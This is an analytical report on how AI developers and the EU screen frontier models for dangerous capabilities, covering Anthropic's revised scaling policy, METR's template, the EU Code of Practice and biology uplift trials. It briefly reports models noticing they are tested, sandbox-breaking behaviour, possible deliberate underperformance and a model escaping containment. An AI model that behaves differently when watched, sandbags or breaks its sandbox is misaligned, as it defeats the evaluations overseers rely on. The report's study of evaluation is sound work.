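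Comparisons of this kind are now a large part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 was still well below the company's human engineers and that the model's AI research skills were on the expected trend line. METR's testing supported this. Anthropic then judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Fable 5, and therefore below the thresholds Fable 5 had not reached. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, also from June, trailed the company's larger models on almost every benchmark.

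Clearing a model by comparing it with one already evaluated takes little work and is often reasonable. If a strong model is safe, a weaker one with similar skills probably is too. But if the first model's evaluation missed a danger, Anthropic would repeat the mistake with each model it cleared by comparison.

### Version 3: reports in place of a trigger

Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. In it, Anthropic describes its safeguards and test results, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that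 risk.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The phrase resembles the old "notably more capable", but the policy attaches no number to it. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after determining that the risks are significantly greater. The policy sets no deadline for that determination, so a slow decision delays publication.

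The new rule was first tested on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that any sensible trigger would have caught. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. On the same day, the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of the danger that the model might act against its developer's wishes. The old numerical threshold would have been more useful for smaller improvements, where a developer and outsiders can honestly disagree about what "significantly" means.

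The new system adds public reporting, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic used the 186-page report to disclose two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, one of them already in heavy use inside the company. It also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. The preliminary assessment produced no comparable public document, so outsiders might never have heard when a model passed it.

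#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Models had clearly come close to its thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It had added safeguards anyway, but this uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also concluded that it could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone, and that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe.

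These arguments explain why Anthropic gave up fixed safeguards for each threshold. They are weaker reasons for dropping the numerical trigger for testing, because a company can test on schedule whatever its competitors do. A better defence is that the trigger no longer had much effect on when Anthropic tested. Anthropic now publishes risk evaluations even for a model like Sonnet 5, which is less capable than its best model, so it seems to test more often than the old rule required. But if Anthropic had published its measurements, outsiders could have checked whether a model had reached the fourfold trigger, and they can't check a judgement in the same way.

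#### The critics' case

In the first of two essays titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, above all the promise not to go ahead with a model it could not make safe. The essay does thank the company for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises. The second essay calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

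Williams and Freund started out negative about the policy and became more positive. They think an honest policy is better than a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and they value the coverage of internal models. Their main remaining worry is self-reporting, because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy guarantees an outside review only if a report both covers a model over the AI research threshold and leaves out information that matters, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

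They also point out that version 3 has no equivalent of AI R&D-4. Anthropic dropped this threshold two weeks after saying, on 10 February, that it was becoming hard to rule out. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not rule it out, the company would have had to make a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain much of the same reasoning, so the practical change may be smaller than it looks. But as with Google's biology alert, a developer removed a warning when its models were close to triggering it.

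### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the doubling of progress

The remaining AI research threshold is much higher. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if the company observes or expects two years of normal AI progress in one year, plausibly because of automation. For example, if models normally gained a factor of 9 in effective compute each year, they would have to gain a factor of 81 in a year.

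This threshold measures a whole company's progress, so no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. Anthropic applied it in November 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a central estimate of 1.88 times the normal rate, close to the threshold of 2, with a 95% range from 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits came out at 2 or more. These results don't rule out a doubling, so the standard in version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to act as though it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so the company can conclude that it hasn't been met because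 the central estimate is below 2.

thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold. For a company that once took the cautious side of every doubtful result, that seems right. A day after the release, Anthropic went most of the way. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company amended its stock market prospectus to say it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

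#### Which version to test

The same release shows why it matters which version of a model testers receive. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released version. METR thought it unlikely that the early version could fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately held back some research skills during training, keeping them at the level of the earlier Opus 5.5.

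For misuse by customers, testing a stronger early version is the cautious choice, since the released model should be no more dangerous. For AI research, it can understate the risk, because the danger comes from models that Anthropic's own staff use, and the company already had a stronger one. METR separately estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. According to thezvi, that estimate refers to the newer internal model. thezvi also suspects that Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it under the threshold. The motive is hard to judge from outside, because limiting what a public model can do for rival AI projects is also a safety measure.

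#### The biology decision

In biology, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.2 could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a *new* weapon. A knowledge test can't measure that, so the company relied on a study in which people had 16 hours to work with the model on a research task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

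Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold.

thezvi agrees with that decision but asks what result would have changed it. The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, and a trigger set in advance would have told readers whether that was a lot. Without one, Anthropic can describe each release as a modest step beyond the last.

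These tests are also becoming harder to trust. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. To judge how the models behave outside tests, Anthropic also monitors training, reads records of internal use and studies their inner workings.

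In a passage of its prospectus that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says it has in the past failed to identify "a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after it has occurred". Its current threshold for the speed of AI research makes late detection likely, because Anthropic compares the rate of progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. A real change of pace may be hard to distinguish from chance until several more models exist.

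## Written rules for other developers: METR's template and the EU Code of Practice

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their screening rules for their own models and can change them when they like. Smaller developers usually have weaker models and much less money for testing. METR has drafted a policy that these developers can copy. The European Union has a code of practice under which developers of the most advanced models agree to screen each model throughout its lifecycle.

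### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft company policy with blanks for the numbers. A company that adopts it can treat a model as safe to build and release, at least as far as catastrophic risk goes, if all of these are true:

- The model scores below the company's trigger on every general benchmark. METR's examples are MMLU, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
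- It also scores below the trigger on every low-cost benchmark for a specific danger. The examples are ProtocolQA (a part of LAB-Bench) and BioLP-Bench for biology, eyeballvul for finding security flaws in code, and LiveCodeBench for AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

A model that meets these conditions needs only the screening tests. If it fails any of them, the company must start the full process. Staff look for tasks that any dangerous model could do, then try to show that this model can't do them even with fine-tuning and good tools. An outside organisation reviews the result. The company repeats the process after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, the same numbers as in Anthropic's old rule. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting that its security is good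 enough for the model's abilities, it stops frontier development until it can.

### Filling in one row

METR gives reference scores for each benchmark and says the triggers for specific dangers should be "significantly below" the scores of both human experts and the reference models. The biology row might look like this, with invented triggers in the last column.

| Benchmark | Human experts | Reference models | Invented trigger score |
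|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | 79% | o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% | 39% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% | 10% |

For ProtocolQA, the company starts from the lowest reference score, 57.4%. As in the invented virology test, it subtracts 8 points for growth between tests and 5 for better prompting, leaving about 44%. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 44% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the company subtracts another 5 to allow for chance and sets the trigger at 39%.

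The trigger couldn't go much lower, because a model that guesses will score 25% if each question has four options. BioLP-Bench leaves even less room, since the same subtractions would put the trigger at about 4%. Setting the trigger at half of GPT-4o's score is a compromise with a smaller safety buffer.

The company also has to test its model the way the reference models were tested. The ProtocolQA figures for o1-preview and GPT-4o are consensus scores, meaning the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts. This usually gives a higher score than a single attempt, so a company that asked each question once could pass a model that a fair comparison would flag.

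The template also requires forecasts of how much training compute a model would need to reach its triggers. Suppose a model scores 30% on ProtocolQA and gains 4.5 points each time compute doubles. It will reach 39% after two doublings, so the company should have its full evaluation ready before it trains a model with four times the compute.

### Why one breach is enough

OpenAI leaves open how many triggers a model must cross. METR's answer is one, which reduces misses and increases false alarms.

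Suppose that each of the two biology tests misses 30% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Both tests would miss a dangerous model 9% of the time, and at least one would flag a harmless model 19% of the time. If all eight of METR's example benchmarks were that accurate and their errors were independent, a rule that required a breach on any one of them would miss almost no dangerous models but would flag 57% of harmless ones. A rule that required a breach on all eight would catch 6% of dangerous models.

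Real benchmarks are much less independent than this. All eight use questions or fairly short tasks, so a model whose main strength is long agentic work could stay below every trigger. If the errors overlapped completely, eight tests would be no better than one, with a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The general benchmarks don't test for biological danger, though they may catch a strong model that the two biology tests underrate.

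Each false alarm commits a small company to expensive testing and outside review, which gives it a reason to fill in the template's blanks with high thresholds. The company can also raise the thresholds later if an internal committee approves, but the template requires a public changelog, so outsiders would at least see the change.

### Reference scores from 2024

METR's reference models all date from 2024, and most of their scores no longer show what leading models can do. The gap is clearest in cybersecurity, where the best score listed on eyeballvul is 14.1%, by Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench before models could manage 12-hour software tasks. On LAB-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro has since done significantly better than earlier models.

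The MMLU scores, from 85.7% to 91.8%, are still close to the best only because that test is saturated. The human-expert scores remain current, since they don't depend on progress in AI.

It would be a mistake for a company to update the table with current models and raise its triggers to match. The template makes sense because the best models of early 2024 were probably not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, so a clearly weaker model should be safe too. The same argument doesn't work with the best models of 2026, some of which their developers treat as dangerous. A model can now be far behind the frontier and still be as capable as one that needed strong safeguards in 2025.

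METR takes account of this in a sample policy for larger developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The August version treats a model as over the threshold if it does about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial, shows otherwise. Those models' scores are a sensible upper limit for any updated reference column, and the triggers should be well below them.

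Leaving the 2024 triggers in place is safer, but a capable new model will probably set off at least one, in which case the template saves the developer no money.

### The EU's two-tier rule

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

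The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text of the relevant chapter of the Code, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years. If the EU doesn't raise the threshold, the Code could apply to some of the developers METR had in mind for its template.

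Under the chapter, signatories run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during development. Depending on the results, they widen the assessment or start a full one. They must also run a full assessment before putting any new model on the EU market, regardless of its lighter-touch results. They must run another after any update that materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, a rule close to Google's. They must also reassess their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a stronger one will follow within a month.

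A screen that misses a dangerous model during development therefore only delays the full evaluation until release. The delay still matters if staff use the model or someone steals it in the meantime. After release, a screen that misses a dangerous update could leave it available to users.

A trigger *point* is when a developer runs the screen, and a trigger *score* is the result that leads to a full evaluation. Developers can define trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or its "affordances", such as the tools it can use. They can also use other criteria, but they must describe and justify their choice. The chapter doesn't explicitly require a trigger score, so a developer could screen on schedule and still decide case by case which results are worrying.

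#### What the lighter tests don't have to meet

The lighter tests are exempt from the whole of Appendix 3, which sets these standards for the full assessment:

- Results must be accurate, reproducible and a good guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Elicitation must be state of the art, match the efforts of likely attackers and reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose.
- Testers must check how well the safeguards work, including under attack.
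- They need relevant expertise and enough access, computing power and time. For most methods, 20 business days is appropriate.
- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless an exception applies.

Some of these exemptions are unavoidable, since no developer can give every checkpoint 20 days of testing. The exemption from elicitation is more worrying, because the developer then needs a lower trigger score to avoid misses. The chapter requires a safety margin for under-elicitation, but only when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, not when screening a checkpoint.

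The safety margin should also reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The chapter doesn't require the random audits that would measure a screen's accuracy, but a developer could make one useful comparison by checking whether its last few screens predicted the result of the full assessment done before release.

### Which similar models can skip part of the assessment

An earlier draft of the Code had a category of "safely derived models", which appears in an older version of METR's sample framework. The final text has "similarly safe or safer models" instead. A developer compares a new model with a "safe reference model", and the new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions:

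- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause that kind of harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light benchmark of general ability and of that specific danger. Developers may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No other known difference, including weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

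A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, its developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The model still needs an assessment before release, but the developer can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate. Fine-tuned versions aren't automatically exempt, because the chapter treats them as versions of the same model.

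The benchmarks for this comparison must meet the Appendix 3 standards, unlike the tests at trigger points. This is sensible because a mistake here can remove outside testing altogether. But it is hard to show that two models are equally capable. Suppose both score 50% on a test. To be 95% confident that the new one isn't more than 2 points better, a developer would need about 3,400 questions. The four biology tests OpenAI used for Astra's High rating have between 60 and 322 each. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the number needed, but tests this short would still leave a lot of doubt.

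A reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have had a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was on the market in time, so Anthropic could in principle use it as a reference model without a new assessment, even though Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's biology threshold. The new model would need safeguards comparable to Opus 4's. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the tests it skipped.

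### How a company might write this down

The November version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns these rules into a policy that a developer could adapt. It suggests lighter tests:

- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or abilities
- before the model runs important internal operations
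- when it shows new abilities on benchmarks

Several of these cover changes that a compute trigger would miss, such as new tools. Doublings of compute also come too far apart late in a training run. If a run uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days, the last doublings come on days 25, 50 and 100, so the rule would require no screen between day 50 and day 100. A check every two weeks would fill that gap, and the Code allows triggers based on time.

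METR leaves the justification for these trigger points blank, so the company would have to explain why a doubling is safe when a fourfold increase might not be. That explanation depends on how fast dangerous abilities grow and how far below the threshold the model is. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code and doesn't represent METR's recommendations.

In the August version, METR describes testing that starts with automated screening and becomes more intensive if the screen, monitoring after release or an incident raises concern. It lists tests a company might use, including Cybench for cyberattacks and the Virology Capabilities Test, but cautions that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into real-world harm.

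The sample's risk tiers also show how quickly written thresholds become outdated. A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. Leading models have probably passed the eight-hour threshold. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so the developers of those models would have to add a higher one.

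### Who has signed, and what they have published

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Meta still has to follow the AI Act but must show compliance in another way.

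Signatories must give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of their framework, including the trigger points. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Some signatories have published trigger points, but few of the numerical ones remain. Google and Anthropic have both dropped the compute and time intervals in their older policies. Google still publishes one trigger point in the Code's sense, which is the end of a round of post-training.

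OpenAI's public summary for the Code is its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework commits OpenAI to automated tests before deployment and says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", but its description of that process sets no interval in time or compute. Readers can therefore learn some of the stages at which Google and OpenAI run tests, but not how much a model can improve between tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that new frameworks from five developers, including these three, sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

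### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require safeguards and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

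The European Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, reports that some of these requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. If a developer's screen missed a dangerous capability, an independent evaluation would be one of the few ways for anyone outside the company to find out.

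The AI Office may find it harder to enforce the lighter tests during training. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official saying that the Commission would not apply the rules to a model still in testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in. Yet under the Commission's own guidelines, which METR quotes in its sample, a model's life begins with its main training run, and developers must assess its risks continuously from then on. If the official's view prevails, a developer that skips its early screens may face no penalty unless the model causes an incident or reaches the market.

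## Biology: from multiple-choice questions to laboratory trials

All the rules described so far depend on screening tests giving some indication of danger. Biology is a good field for checking this because researchers have tested the same generation of models on question sets and with novices in a real laboratory. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, novices with access to o3 and rival models did no better at the main laboratory task than novices without access.

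### What the questions ask, and how models score

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the simplest of the common question sets. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains that the experts who wrote the questions avoided publishing hazardous information by asking about closely related knowledge, such as what a dangerous procedure builds on. A model can therefore score well without knowing any hazardous information.

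WMDP scores hardly differ among strong models any more. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on an open coding model, four open models scored between 78% and 86%. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports 84% for Nova Premier, two points above the related Nova Pro. These figures rank models but don't show how a biologist would score.

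Models can earn some of those marks without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tested three models on the four answers without the question, and they still picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. The right answer may, for example, be longer or more carefully worded than the others. One of the three models, Llama 3.3, reportedly had training data ending in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. Newer models may have memorised them, since the questions are public.

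If a model scores 80% and got 52% of the answers it didn't know through shortcuts, it knew 58% of the answers. If it guessed at random instead, it knew 73%. The researchers removed the questions most open to shortcuts, which left 868.

Inflated scores cause false alarms rather than misses, but they also make real differences in knowledge look smaller. If a model can use shortcuts, going from knowing nothing to knowing everything raises its score by 48 points instead of 75, so a developer comparing a new checkpoint with an old one is more likely to overlook a gain.

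LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work. Each of the 108 questions in its ProtocolQA part describes a procedure with one serious error planted, and the model must identify the correction that would make the procedure work. The best models of 2024 were already close to human experts when they had answers to choose from. OpenAI's version requires a written answer, so a model can't work backwards from the options, and GPT-6 Astra still scored well below the experts on it. A developer could find its model close to expert level or well below it, depending on the answer format.

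The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are about experiments that have gone wrong, and many include an image. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and the three dozen experts who took parts of it averaged 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the web.

The experts' low average comes largely from the scoring. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes all the true ones and no others. On a question with five statements, an expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A model that judges each one correctly 90% of the time will score 59%, about where the best models now are. The gap between 22% and 59% may therefore reflect a much smaller gap in the quality of each piece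 of advice.

The latest models score between 55% and 61%. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It still counts any score above the expert average as notable, so this trigger now flags every new model it makes. Small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%.

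Scores from different developers are even harder to compare, because some developers use only the questions without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the VCT and gives an expert score of 21% on the rest.

### Two studies of novices, at a computer and at the bench

A model's own score doesn't show what a person could do with its help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this with computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through question sets, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, over two months. On some tasks they could use only the internet, and on others they could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer tasks, usually one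 each, either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. The 153 novices had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their safety filters were off. An independent statistician randomly assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

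The team's preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three middle tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Study | Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
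| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

#### The computer study

On the VCT and the pathogen questions, novices with models outscored the experts, who had no models. Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 as though it were a ratio of accuracies.

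The question-set results come from only ten people, who knew when they had access to the models. A few of them also found questions from LAB-Bench and another public exam posted online. The gain is too large for these problems to explain fully, but its exact size is uncertain.

The longest virology task was an exception. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this left little for the models to add. If so, models help novices partly by pointing them to the right document.

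These are still test scores. They show that novices can relay a model's answers, but often lose some accuracy in doing so. On LAB-Bench, the best model working alone scored 61%, and novices with models scored 42%.

#### The laboratory trial

In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval is wide, with the success rate with models ranging from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate.

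The team had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records predicted rates of 12% and 27%. Both groups in the trial did far worse than the team or the forecasters expected, so the trial was too small for its purpose. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

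Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial, though a full evaluation, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 310 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

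Other results are more favorable to the models. People who used them grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the main outcome. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

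### Trials of planning on paper

Developers themselves more often test whether a model helps people write a plan, which is much quicker than laboratory work but more realistic than a question set. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through contractors. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

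Because the groups were so small, chance could have strongly affected the 2.5-fold gain that Anthropic reported. If plan scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the difference between the average scores of two groups of nine would be uncertain by about 20 points either way.

Anthropic had already run a hands-on experiment with basic laboratory procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). This matches the gap between written-test and laboratory results in the larger studies, although the 2024 experiment used an older model.

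Anthropic has since run planning trials with newer models. *Section 2*, a digest of its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in virology. The control group's average score was 0.27, and the highest average was 0.68, for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Published summaries of the trial give different exact averages, but all show a large gain. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but a plan with four critical mistakes would probably still fail.

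Five months later, Anthropic relied on expert judgement for Mythos 5.1. Biologists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and their median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on which experts the developer asks.

Anthropic also asked five teams to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using AI models. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise suggests that models now help trained people work outside their specialty, but it couldn't measure how much they help because no group worked without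 a model.

### A false alarm about bench work

The question sets most likely gave a false alarm about novices doing laboratory work in mid-2025. o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT, and Anthropic had given Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards a month before the trial began. But trial participants with access to these and several other models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without them.

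The trial can't show whether those models were below a developer's capability threshold. A typical threshold covers the whole route to a weapon, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory, but Hong and colleagues provided the materials and the laboratory. They also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to complete one project from start to finish. Real attackers might be more skilled or have more than eight weeks. The result also wouldn't apply to experts, for whom METR thinks trials will be much harder to design.

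Anthropic's safeguards were still reasonable given what it knew in May 2025. But a developer that wants to use VCT scores to predict how much a model helps with laboratory work needs to know why the prediction failed. If novices lacked manual skill, better models may not help them much. But if the models gave bad advice, high scores could start to predict real help as soon as the advice improves.

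#### Skill that people learn by doing

Biologists call know-how that is hard to write down "tacit knowledge". Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that people learn to carry them out through practice under a mentor. Even moving liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts to learn. On this view, a model that writes perfect instructions does not remove the main obstacle. Consistent with this, both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like.

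Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial supports them too, because more than half the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, even though growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge. Participants did worst at assembling DNA and producing the virus.

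#### Wrong advice

To assemble the DNA, participants first had to work out from the sequences of 17 fragments which ones would make two target molecules, and by what method. This step needed no manual skill, so models should be most likely to help here.

Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had ordered the right ones. Since only 12 of them succeeded, laboratory skill looked like the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many had ordered the right fragments along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and 4 more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

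The 41% success rate is probably too high for novices in general, because people who solve the puzzle may also be better with their hands. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. Since this is an upper estimate, bad advice may have reduced the AI group's success rate on this task by up to half.

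This is the strongest evidence against attributing everything to tacit skill. It also shows a weakness in the screen, because experts write VCT questions in technical language and include the details needed to answer them. A novice may leave out the important detail and can't tell when the answer is wrong.

#### Poor use of the models

The novices may also have got less from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment can be very useful. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this too, since models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them.

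Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the whole problem. Knowing what to ask probably matters more than asking often, though the team could test this only on one task.

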